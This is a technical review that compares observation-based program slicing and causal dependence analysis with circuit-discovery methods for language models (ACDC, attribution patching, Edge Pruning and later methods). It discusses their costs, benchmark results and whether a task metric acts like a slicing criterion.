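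| Delta debugging with a window | 204,930 | 1,205 | 147,360 | 1,211 |
| Critical slicing | 1,481 | 670 | 1,490 | 825 (does not build) |

Delta debugging needed more than ten times as many builds as ORBS. With the window added, it deleted 43 more lines of Notepad than ORBS working from the bottom, but needed 26 times as many builds. That could be worthwhile for someone who needs the smallest possible slice of a small program, but is hard to justify for anything larger.

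### Slicing part of bash

The group's main test of scale was bash, the program that runs typed commands on many Linux computers. Its source has about 118,000 lines in eight languages, and the group knew of no other slicer that could handle it. As the criterion, they chose a variable in a function that converts text to whole numbers, and they used bash's own arithmetic tests as the input. These tests reach the criterion 80,425 times, so a slice has to reproduce that many values in the same order.

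ORBS sliced two files with a total of 10,804 lines and left the rest of bash as it was. It deleted 9,417 lines, or 87%, in 42,793 builds and 5,370 runs. This took six hours of processor time and eleven hours of elapsed time. The parallel version with four window sizes took a little over three hours. One of the two files defines the grammar of bash's input language, and only 88 of the 849 non-empty lines in its grammar section remained.

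When the criterion covered only the first 100 values, ORBS deleted 9,927 lines. The group then added a 1,100-line file for matching file names. None of that file runs during the arithmetic tests, but six of its lines stayed in the slice because other code refers to them and bash would not build without them. Deletion therefore keeps some lines that have no effect on the criterion.

These figures are for one criterion, and there was no static slice of bash to compare them with. The result also seems sensitive to the tool's details. The 2013 version, which worked from the top, deleted only 3,586 lines in the test with all 80,425 values, and neither paper explains why the later version did so much better.

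### What a successful run guarantees

ORBS checks that a slice gives the right values on the tested inputs, but the slice may fail on any other input. The two-line slice of Gallagher and Binkley's program, for instance, would be wrong if x could be negative. Static slicing avoids this risk because it is conservative, but it produces larger slices.

The guarantee also covers only the setting in which ORBS ran the tests. Binkley and colleagues found that changing the compiler's options could make a slice of bash crash on the same input. In an example from the 2013 paper, a slice works only because an old value happens to remain in memory. Binkley and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a strength, since the slice reflects how the program behaves on a particular computer. That seems reasonable for a programmer investigating a fault on one machine, but it is less helpful for someone who wants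 to know what the source code means.

The layout of the code matters too, because ORBS deletes lines, whatever they contain. In one experiment, the group put every symbol of an 18-line program on its own line. ORBS could then shorten x = x + j to x = j, since x was 0 at that point. A slicer that keeps or removes whole statements could not have done this. Slicing the program this way took 494 builds, which suggests that splitting code so finely is practical only for very small programs.

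A later slicer deletes structural units of the code instead of lines. It tries large units first, such as whole functions, then the parts inside them. In tests on twenty programs, Binkley and colleagues found that its slices were mostly about the same size as those of the line-based slicer. Skipping very small units made the newer slicer 3.4 times faster, but its slices were about 9% larger.

The same paper describes a more general definition of these slices, for uses such as slicing pictures or engineering models, where there may be no variable to watch. The criterion becomes (O, R, I), where O is an observer that records some behaviour, R is a rule for deciding whether two observations match, and I is again a set of inputs. In ordinary ORBS, O records a variable's values and R requires them to be identical. The paper uses a more lenient rule for some of its larger systems.

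### Measuring the strength of a dependence

ORBS determines only whether a line can be deleted, not how much it matters. In *Causal Program Dependence Analysis*, Lee, Binkley and colleagues (2021) leave the code in place and overwrite the values it produces to estimate how often a change in one part of a program changes another.

*Causal program dependence analysis* (Lee, Binkley and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, gives a simple example of why this is useful. In both b = a + 42 and b = (a == 42), b is data dependent on a, so an ordinary dependence graph has the same arrow for both. But any change to a changes b in the first, while the second only records whether a equals 42, so most changes to a have no effect on b.

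The method first collects a large set of observations:

1. Add a helper function to every assignment, function parameter, test and return value. Run the program on a set of test inputs and save the sequence of values at each of these points.
2. Choose one point and run the tests again, with the helper function overwriting the value there every time the program reaches it.
3. At every other point, record a 1 if the sequence of values changed and a 0 if it did not.
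4. Repeat with different replacement values and for every point in the program.

The replacements should resemble values that the program might produce. For a true-or-false value, the method uses the opposite. For a number, it draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the values seen in the original runs.

The next step is to work out which effects are direct. If overwriting A changes C, the effect may pass entirely through B. For each candidate, the 2021 method tests whether knowing if that candidate changed helps predict a change in C, given which other candidates changed. If it doesn't help, the method removes the arrow from that candidate to C.

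Exact comparisons of this kind work poorly because the probabilities are estimates from samples. In the 2025 paper, Lee and colleagues tested the method on a parking-fee program whose dependence graph, drawn by hand, has 112 arrows. The method found 108 of them but added 93 false ones. When it ignored differences in probability below 0.002, it found 103 and added only 6 false ones. Raising the threshold to 0.1 removed all the false arrows but left only 26 real ones. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer a second method, which looks for a smallest set of points in which at least one changed whenever C did. This method found 106 of the real arrows and added 2 false ones.

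The strength of the dependence of B on A is a difference between two probabilities:

*strength = P(B changes, if A is made to change) − P(B changes, if A is kept the same)*

A has to be made to change, since A and B might often change together only because both depend on something else. In that case, changing A alone would leave B as it was. The calculation uses the graph to correct for such common causes. A second measure, direct dependence, also holds constant everything else that feeds directly into B.

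The method can recognise some chains of dependence that carry no effect, as in this program:

```
while (p(i)) {
    if (q(c)) {
        x = f();
        c = g();
    }
    i = h(i);
}
return x;
```

The line `c = g()` affects the test `q(c)`, the test controls `x = f()`, and `x = f()` sets the result. A static slicer follows these three dependences and keeps `c = g()`. But the program reaches `c = g()` only after `x = f()` has run, and running `x = f()` again gives `x` the same value. Lee and colleagues overwrote the value of `c` at `c = g()`, found that the result never changed, and so measured a strength of zero.

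The measured strengths depend on the test inputs. Another of their programs checks whether three lengths can form a triangle. The direct dependence of this check on the first length was 0.51 over all 125 combinations of lengths from 1 to 5, but 0.97 over the 65 combinations that form a triangle, because changing one side of a valid triangle can easily leave three lengths that can't form one.

### Using strength to find faults

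Lee and colleagues applied the method to fault localisation, the task of finding the code responsible for a failed test. They assumed that a faulty part affects the output more strongly in failing tests than in passing ones. They therefore scored each part by the average strength of its effect on the output in failing tests minus the average in passing tests.

They tested this on 92 faults in seven small C programs from the Siemens suite, a standard collection. They compared it with spectrum-based fault localisation, which ranks statements by how often failing and passing tests run them. Statements that always run together get the same score, so this ranking has many ties, and its results depend on the tie-breaking rule.

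| Faults ranked in the top | Causal analysis | Spectrum-based, average rank for ties | Spectrum-based, ties in line order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| 5 | 27 | 17 | 18 |
| 10 | 43 | 31 | 40 |

The paper emphasises the comparison that gives tied lines their average rank, in which causal analysis ranks 8 faults first and the spectrum-based method ranks 3 first. If ties are instead broken by line order, the spectrum-based method ranks more faults first than causal analysis does, and nearly as many in the top ten. Dynamic slices did much worse than either method, because everything in a slice is tied.

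Most of the advantage comes from one program, *tcas*, which helps aircraft avoid collisions. Causal analysis placed 23 of the program's 34 faults in the top ten, while the spectrum-based method with average ranks placed 10. For the other six programs together, causal analysis placed 20 and the spectrum-based method 21. *Tcas* is mostly a series of logical formulas with few branches, so passing and failing tests run nearly the same statements, and counting runs gives little information about which statement is faulty. Overwriting values can still show which formula affects the result.

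The method did worse on *replace*, a text search-and-replace program, with 9 of 24 faults in the top ten against 13. Its causal graph can't contain cycles, but the loops in *replace* create many circular dependences. The 2021 method broke these cycles by deleting arrows, which sometimes removed real dependences. In the 2025 version, Lee and colleagues treat each pass through a loop separately, then merge the results. They did not repeat the ranking of 92 faults with this version. Their one debugging example is a fault in *tcas*, where a programmer wrote > instead of >=. Of the 37 candidates in the dynamic slice, 15 had a strength above 0.5 in the failing test. The faulty one had the weakest effect of those 15 in the passing tests.

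## How circuit discovery methods choose edges

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and therefore about 10^9,780 possible circuits, far too many to test. Three influential methods narrow the search. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) removes edges one at a time, edge attribution patching scores all edges at once, and Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

All three use pairs of original and corrupted prompts, and they treat an edge as removed when it carries its value from the corrupted one. ACDC and Edge Pruning usually compare the result with the full model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions for the next token:

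*D(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens y of P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))*

Here P(y) is the probability the full model gives token y, and Q(y) is the probability the circuit gives it. The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical. If the full model were certain of the right name and the circuit gave it a probability of one half, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69.

### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

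Researchers who traced circuits by hand usually started at the output and patched their way back through the model. Conmy and colleagues automated this part of the work. The user supplies the prompts, a graph of the model and a threshold, τ. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the full graph as the current circuit, and list its nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. Go to the next node on the list and choose one of the edges that enter it.
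3. Run the original prompts with this edge, and every edge removed so far, carrying values from the corrupted prompts. Measure the divergence from the full model, averaged over the prompts.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node until the list ends.

With G for the full model and H for the current circuit, the test for removing an edge e is:

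*D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ*

The result of each test depends on which edges ACDC has already removed. Suppose two heads, P and Q, both pass the right name to the output, and either is enough alone. Removing one head's edge to the logits raises the divergence to only 0.03, but removing both edges raises it to 0.8. If τ is 0.1, ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other, because removing that one too would raise the divergence by another 0.77.

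ACDC closely resembles ORBS, the observation-based slicer. ORBS treats two interchangeable lines of code as ACDC treats two interchangeable edges, and both methods work backward. Working backward helps ACDC because once a component has no remaining path to the output, its incoming edges have no effect and ACDC can remove them all.

ORBS is stricter than ACDC because it accepts only an exact match with the original program, so errors on the tested inputs can't build up. ACDC compares each trial with the current circuit, and every removal may add almost τ to the divergence. A thousand removals at a τ of 0.01 could in principle add nearly 10, although a removal can also reduce the divergence. Unlike ORBS, ACDC also makes only one pass, so it doesn't recheck an edge it has kept, even if a later removal makes that edge unnecessary.

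The order of the tests can also matter. By default, ACDC tests a node's incoming edges from later layers to earlier ones. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which a different order changed the results.

ACDC's main drawback is that it has to run the model for every edge it tests. In Khadka's experiments on GPT-2 small, a search took between about 3,400 and 20,000 runs. That is fewer than the number of edges, presumably because edges into disconnected components don't need to be tested. Larger models have many more edges; CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, has 3.9 million.

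Conmy and colleagues' best-known result is for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and together they covered all five of its component types.

ACDC gave uneven results when Conmy and colleagues tested it on five tasks with known circuits, varying τ and counting the correct and incorrect edges it kept. It did better than both of the older pruning methods they had adapted for comparison on three tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than. It worked well on a task about completing Python documentation when it used the task's own metric instead of the KL divergence, but the same change made it worse on IOI. It also tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely, and it did poorly on two tiny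 models unless the values on removed edges were set to zero.

For the language models, the reference circuits were ones that people had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues expected them to include some unnecessary edges and omit some important ones. The IOI reference circuit has 1,041 edges, so it could have many errors of both kinds.

### Edge attribution patching: scoring every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced ACDC's thousands of runs with an estimate. A gradient shows how fast the task metric changes as a number inside the model changes, and one backward pass through the model yields the gradients for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies an edge's gradient by the change that patching would make to its value:

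*score = (corrupted value − original value) · gradient of the metric*

An edge carries a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose an edge carries (1.0, 0.5) on the original prompt and (0.2, 0.7) on the corrupted one, a change of (−0.8, 0.2), and the gradient of the logit difference is (2, −1). The score is (−0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × −1) = −1.8, so EAP predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 1.8.

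For each pair of prompts, the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has. It averages the absolute value of each edge's score over the pairs and keeps the k edges with the highest averages.

Edge attribution patching can't use the KL divergence from the full model as its metric. With nothing patched, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every edge gets the same score. Syed and colleagues therefore used metrics such as the logit difference.

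Like critical slicing, EAP evaluates each part with everything else intact, so when two parts can replace each other, such as the edges from heads P and Q, it can discard both. Critical slicing runs the program after each deletion, while EAP only estimates each edge's effect by extrapolating from a slope.

That extrapolation can be inaccurate. Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the measured effects of patching on a small model that completes Python documentation, and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The scores were about twice as large as the measured effects. For the most extreme edges, the metric changed quickly at first as the value moved towards its corrupted version, then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change.

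EAP nevertheless recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, which is surprising for an approximation to the very thing ACDC measures. A rough ranking may be enough to separate the important edges from the thousands that do almost nothing. Syed and colleagues also ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept, which worked better than EAP alone on the documentation task. They recommend this combination, since ACDC then has far fewer edges to test. (Their paper describes ACDC's cost as exponential in the number of nodes, but one test per edge makes it roughly quadratic at worst.)

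In 2024, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov introduced a more accurate variant, EAP-IG (integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and original inputs. For example, if the metric depends on a single value e as 2e − e², and patching changes e from 1 to 0, the metric falls from 1 to 0. But its slope at e = 1 is zero, so plain EAP gives the edge a score of zero. The average slope between 0 and 1 is 1, and multiplying it by the change in e gives the correct drop of 1.

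In a real model the estimate is not exact, because the usual version shifts the whole input, which changes the values on all the edges together. The method also still scores each edge separately, without testing any combination. With the usual five points, it takes about five times as much computation as EAP, but much less than ACDC. It is the recommended default in the software toolkit that *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes.

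### Edge Pruning: learning which edges to keep

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, state circuit discovery as a single optimisation problem. They look for the circuit C that solves:

*minimise the average of D(full model‖C) over the prompt pairs, subject to 1 − |C| / |G| ≥ c*

|C| and |G| are the numbers of edges in the circuit and the full model, and c is the required sparsity, meaning the share of edges that must go. Slicing fixes the accuracy and tries to reduce the size, whereas Edge Pruning fixes the size and tries to reduce the mismatch.

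Gradient descent can't solve this problem directly, since an edge is either in the circuit or out of it. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore give every edge a mask, z, that can take any value from 0 to 1. What a component receives along the edge is a mixture:

*z × original value + (1 − z) × corrupted value*

A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 removes it. At 0.3, the edge carries 30% of its original value and 70% of its corrupted value. The output now changes smoothly with the masks, so gradient descent can adjust all of them together while the model's own weights stay fixed. It minimises this loss:

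*loss = divergence from the full model + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²*

Here, s is the current sparsity and t is a target that rises during training. The last two terms penalise a circuit with too many edges. Their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, increase while the sparsity is below the target, so the pressure to remove edges grows until the circuit is small enough.

Masks that settled around 0.5 would not define a circuit, so Bhaskar and colleagues draw each mask at random during training from a hard concrete distribution. They take a random number between 0 and 1, rescale it to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and then set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many masks therefore land exactly on 0 or 1, and training adjusts how likely each outcome is.

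Each component also has its own mask, which multiplies the masks of all its outgoing edges. This lets training remove many edges at once, and without it the method had trouble reaching high sparsity. After training, the method sets every mask to 0 or 1 using a cut-off such as 0.5.

The gradient for each edge depends on the current masks of all the other edges. If the masks for heads P and Q both fell, the divergence would rise, and gradient updates would raise at least one of them again. Unlike ACDC, Edge Pruning can restore an edge that it had almost removed.

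None of the classical slicers works like this, because a program can't carry out 30% of an assignment, and a failed run gives no gradient to show which lines to restore. Delta debugging deletes lines in groups, but each line is still either present or absent.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 small. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the full model as closely with 98.8% of the edges removed as ACDC did with 96.8% removed, so ACDC's circuit had 2.65 times as many edges. With only one template, the methods' results were much closer, perhaps because a simple task gives edges less opportunity to interact.

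A further test used a larger IOI dataset and had each method remove about 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so the circuits from ACDC and EAP did worse than guessing at this size. Edge Pruning took nearly the same time regardless of the amount of data because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same. They tested plain EAP rather than EAP-IG, so the table probably understates how well gradient-based scoring can work.

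"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" also tests the method on two small transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a written program into a network, so the correct circuit is known. At each position in a list, one model outputs the fraction of items so far that are the letter x. The other model reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. The test replaced the values carried by removed edges with zeros, and ACDC had also recovered both circuits that way, so the result doesn't favour either method.

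The test on CodeLlama-13B was a bigger advance because the model is over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". Bhaskar and colleagues looked for one circuit using a prompt with instructions and another using a prompt with three worked examples.

The instruction circuit had 1,041 edges and was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit for worked examples had 1,464 edges and was right 87.25% of the time, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, and each also did fairly well on the other's prompts, which suggests the model handles both kinds of prompt in similar ways. The search needed 32 high-end graphics processors. A circuit of a thousand edges is still hard for a person to understand.

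### How the methods rank on shared benchmarks

Each of these papers chose its own tasks and scores, which makes their results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with fixed prompts, four language models and a hidden test set. Besides IOI, the tasks cover arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science. The benchmark measures a circuit's faithfulness as:

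*f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))*

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every edge removed. A circuit with the same average logit difference as the full model scores 1, and a circuit with a larger one scores above 1.

Each method must supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upward. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness (f) against size and summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and a higher value means the circuits do the task better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and a value closer to 0 means the circuits behave more like the model.

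In the first results, EAP-IG had the best average score on both measures. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking of edges.

Mueller and colleagues also tried patching each edge separately and measuring the exact effect, which is the true equivalent of critical slicing. This scored 0.02 on the same task, but 0.49 on IOI in another small model, Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. The exact method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain the result. They also point out that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. But a mask-learning method that considers many edges together wasn't the best either, so interactions between edges can't be the whole explanation.

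The first results didn't include ACDC or Edge Pruning, so they don't show how the three methods above compare. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark that did include Edge Pruning. One team averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning initialized with EAP-IG's scores. The averaged scores gave a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG.

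Another team noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive for some prompts and negative for others. They rescored the edges on repeated samples of the prompts and dropped those whose scores kept changing sign. This gave some of the best CMD scores in the competition, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, the team's CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG.

By September 2026, a mask-learning method called MAttr led the benchmark's leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. MAttr, described in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), trains a score for every edge or component. Each training step picks a circuit size k at random, turns the scores into masks that add up to k, and adjusts the scores so that the masked model prefers the right answer more strongly. A single training run produces a ranking that can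 supply circuits of every size, whereas Edge Pruning needs a new run for each size.

MAttr's lead is on CPR, but its average CPR of 5.6 is far from faithfulness in the ordinary sense. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. CMD is at least the gap between CPR and 1, so MAttr's average CMD must be at least about 4.6. EAP-IG's average CMD on the hidden test set is about 0.07. MAttr's circuits prefer the right answer much more strongly than the model they come from, as they are trained to do.

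Arora and colleagues recognise that the logit difference used in CPR has no upper limit, so a very high score at one circuit size can make up for a low score at another. Large circuits also dominate the average, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They propose a measure that counts how often the circuit still ranks the right answer above the wrong one and gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, MAttr scores either higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on how they divide up the model.

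A newer method, JuntaLearner, addresses the problem of heads like P and Q by patching whole sets of components and learning which sets have the largest effect (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026, *Slaying the Hydra*). The sets start large, to reveal components that matter only in combination, and shrink during training to separate the important members from the rest. The method can also hold later components at their original values so that they can't compensate for the patch.

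In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, some backup heads take over when the main ones stop working. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each group without holding anything else fixed, the backups had a larger effect than the main heads (0.74 against 0.14). When they held other components fixed, the main heads had the larger effect (1.16 against 0.60).

On the benchmark's public test set, using circuits made of whole components, JuntaLearner's CMD averaged about 0.24 over twelve combinations of model and task, compared with about 0.92 for MAttr's published circuits. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance.

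The benefit of testing components in sets is less clear in the main JuntaLearner experiments, which selected only attention heads. With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner scored 0.59 for faithfulness, the same as patching each head separately. On a measure of how much damage removing the circuit does, it scored 0.65, against 0.64 for separate patching. It was four to seven times faster than separate patching on Llama 3.1, the largest model, but slower on the two smaller ones.

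Which method ranks first therefore depends on the measure. EAP-IG is still a strong choice for finding circuits that behave like the model, and a high CPR is not evidence that a new method does this better. Results are also mixed on the older test of recovering circuits found by hand. *IBCircuit* (2026) introduces another mask-learning method, which did better than earlier methods on IOI but worse than ACDC on Greater-Than.

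### Learning a search that transfers between tasks

Every method so far starts from scratch on each new task. In the MechRL project, Khadka asked whether a system could learn how to search and apply that skill to other tasks. He used reinforcement learning, which rewards good sequences of decisions, to train a neural network to remove edges from GPT-2 small's graph.

EAP-IG first reduces the graph to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step, the trained network can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 of these edges, remove all remaining edges out of one component, or stop. One run of GPT-2 small then measures the effect of the whole step. The reward increases as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness drops below a target.

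Like ACDC and ORBS, MechRL makes each removal permanent and chooses the next based on earlier ones. It can also remove several edges in one step, similar to the deletion window in ORBS, but the edges don't have to be next to each other. When picking a group, the network rescores the remaining edges after each choice, so it can learn not to remove both edges when either can replace the other.

Khadka trained the network on twelve tasks, four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and the documentation task. He then applied it to seven new tasks, first without further training and then after brief training on each. He also trained networks from scratch on the new tasks. Even with more than twice as much training, most of these produced larger circuits than the original network did, typically about 1.65 times the size. The original network had evidently learned something about pruning that carried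 over to the new tasks.

The table shows how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9 on five of the ten tasks in Khadka's comparison. Faithfulness here is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the KL divergence with every edge removed.

| Task | ACDC: edges | ACDC: runs | EAP-IG: edges | MechRL: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
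| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 6,590 | 700 | 440 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 9,599 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Country capitals | 113 (reached only 0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (reached only 0.89) | 650 (reached only 0.89) |

ACDC found a smaller circuit than MechRL on nine of the ten tasks. On the tenth, country capitals, it never came close to the target. EAP-IG did well on Greater-Than, where a few edges largely determine the output, but it needed thousands of edges on tasks that depend on many parts of the model.

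MechRL took about 2,500 runs per task, fewer than ACDC. But the last three tasks in the table were new to it, and training for each one beforehand took roughly 40,000 more runs, several times as many as a full ACDC search. The original training took about 600,000 runs. Khadka accepts that the method saves no computation overall and presents it as evidence that a search procedure can transfer.

To test whether EAP-IG's scores alone would have produced equally good circuits, Khadka compared each MechRL circuit with the same number of EAP-IG's highest-scoring edges. MechRL's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten tasks. Between 30% and 50% of its edges were not among EAP-IG's highest-scoring ones. Removing these lower-scoring edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten tasks, so the network had found useful edges that their individual scores undervalued.

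However, it can't recover an edge that the initial selection left out. Khadka excluded induction, a well-studied task in which a model continues a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit for it needed an initial selection of around 16,000 edges, about half of the graph. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes another attempt to learn a reusable method. It uses models with known circuits as test cases, so that each edge can be checked directly, but the approach hasn't yet been tested on larger, real-world models, whose circuits aren't known.

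## Whether a task metric plays the role of a slicing criterion

A slicing criterion specifies what a slice must preserve. The task metric in circuit discovery plays roughly the same role, since a search keeps the edges that affect the metric and discards the others. But a criterion contains more than a metric does, and some metrics impose requirements that no slicing criterion does.

### Matching the parts

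Weiser's criterion names a statement and a set of variables, and Korel and Laski's adds an input. Later theorists found more choices hidden in these definitions. Binkley, Danicic and colleagues (2006), in *Theoretical foundations of dynamic program slicing*, identify three independent dimensions in the criteria for dynamic slices. Mastroeni and Zanardini (2016), in *Abstract Program Slicing*, give a general criterion with five parts:

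- the inputs on which the slice must agree with the program
- the variables to compare
- the line at which to compare them, and which of its executions count
- whether the slice must also follow the original path
- the property of the variables that must agree, which may be their exact value or something looser, such as their sign

An IOI search in GPT-2 small has counterparts for most parts of a slicing criterion. The prompts correspond to the program's inputs. IOI is closest to conditioned slicing, which falls between static and dynamic slicing and covers all inputs that satisfy some condition, because the IOI prompts are all sentences with the same structure. The search uses only a sample of these sentences, much as ORBS uses only a set of test inputs.

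In a task metric, the variables are the model's output logits, and the point in the program is the last token position, where the model predicts the next word. A task can also use several positions. For a task on repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues took 40 passages of 300 tokens and scored only the predictions that completed a repeated pair of tokens. A slicing criterion can similarly include a line in a loop on only some passes. The requirement to follow the original path does not matter here because every component of the network runs on every input.

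In *Seeing is Slicing*, Yoo, Binkley and Eastman also include in the slicing criterion the files that ORBS may delete lines from. The counterpart in a neural network is the choice of graph, which determines what a search can remove. For example, one older pruning method that Conmy and colleagues adapted originally removed only attention heads and left every MLP layer in place.

| Part of the specification | Program slice | IOI circuit |
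|---|---|---|
| Inputs | all, one, or a chosen set | the prompts |
| What to observe | a set of variables | the output logits, or a quantity computed from them |
| Where to observe it | a statement | the last token position |
| Test of agreement | identical values | a distance or score, with a threshold τ |
| Parts open to removal | statements, or lines in chosen files | edges of the chosen graph |
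| Corrupted prompts | no counterpart | sentences with other names |

The corrupted prompts have no counterpart in program slicing because a slice runs on the same input as the original program. A circuit needs two inputs. Conmy and colleagues write its output as H(x, x′), where x is the original prompt and x′ is the corrupted one that supplies values for the removed edges. The corrupted prompt affects only how the circuit behaves. The full model's output on x is the same whatever x′ is, so x′ can't be part of a description of what to preserve, even if we count each pair of prompts as a single input.

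The corrupted prompts help define the task. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the corrupted version of an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence replaces a name with a random one. The task is then to choose the right name over a random name, which is different from simply producing the right name. Conmy and colleagues formally define a task as a set of prompts that show some pattern in the model's predictions, together with a set of prompts that lack it.

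Experiments by Conmy and colleagues show that the metric and the corrupted prompts each affect the result. They scored how well ACDC recovered each task's hand-found circuit, with 1 being perfect. On IOI, the score was 0.87 with the KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. On Greater-Than, it fell from 0.85 to 0.46 when they replaced the KL divergence with that task's own metric. In the Tracr models, they had to scramble the position information in the corrupted prompts, because otherwise the search missed every component that depended only on a token's position.

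The whole task specification plays the role of a slicing criterion, and the metric is only one part of it. Asking for the circuit behind a logit difference without specifying prompts or corrupted prompts is like asking for a slice on the variable TOTAL without specifying a line of the program.

### A quantity to observe or a test of equality

The logit difference fits the role of an observed variable well. Imagine GPT-2 small as a program with one extra line at the end:

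```
d = logit_John - logit_Mary
```

A slice on d has to preserve the difference between the two logits but not their individual values, so it can leave out a component that raises both equally. Slicing theory already allows for combined quantities like this. One of Mastroeni and Zanardini's criteria preserves only the sign of the product of two variables, so 3 and −5 are equivalent to any other pair whose product is negative.

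A slicer would compare the logit difference d on each input, whereas circuit researchers usually average it over the prompts first. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.56 on every prompt, and a circuit has 1.00 on half of them and 6.12 on the other half. The averages match, although the circuit's logit difference differs from the model's on every prompt.

The KL divergence compares the outputs of two models, unlike the logit difference, which can be computed for one model alone. It therefore serves as a test of equality, and the observed quantity is the model's whole output, the probability of every possible next token. An exact slice on that output would need a divergence of zero. Errors on different prompts can't cancel out, because the divergence is never negative. Conmy and colleagues consider it the least flawed of the metrics they tried, partly because it doesn't require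 specifying a right and a wrong answer.

The general definition of observation-based slicing separates two roles, the observer and the matching rule. KL divergence, together with a threshold, serves as a matching rule. Logit difference serves as an observer, so researchers must still choose a matching rule to go with it. Circuit researchers use the word "metric" for both measures.

When agreement is exact, the choice of which quantity to observe matters little, as long as that quantity contains enough information. Mastroeni and Zanardini prove that a slice on a stricter criterion is also a slice on any looser one. So a circuit that reproduced every probability exactly would also reproduce the logit difference.

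This guarantee fails once agreement is approximate. Suppose the full model gives John a probability of 49% and Mary 1.4%, a logit difference of about 3.56. A circuit halves Mary's probability and spreads the other half over words other than the two names. The KL divergence is less than 0.003, but the logit difference rises by log 2, or about 0.69, to about 4.25. The divergence weights each token by its probability under the full model, so a change in the probability of an unlikely name has little effect on it.

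In a more extreme case, from Conmy and colleagues' results on the Python documentation task, ACDC kept 34 of 1,377 edges when run with the KL divergence and a threshold of 0.095. The resulting circuit was very similar to one that other researchers had found by hand. The full model's average logit difference on this task is 0.48, but the 34-edge circuit's was −1.7, which means that on average it gave a wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one. A run that used the logit difference kept 98 edges and reached 0.32. The larger circuit had an advantage, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two metrics. But the 34-edge circuit shows that a circuit can pass a KL test, at a threshold researchers use, without preserving the answer.

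Observing the whole output can also make the circuit include too much. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of the prompt "Generate a question with a", which GPT-2 small completes with "question". This is partly due to induction, since "question" followed "a" earlier in the prompt. But the prediction also depends on what usually follows "a" and on any other patterns in the text. A circuit that preserves every output probability has to include the components that produce all of these effects.

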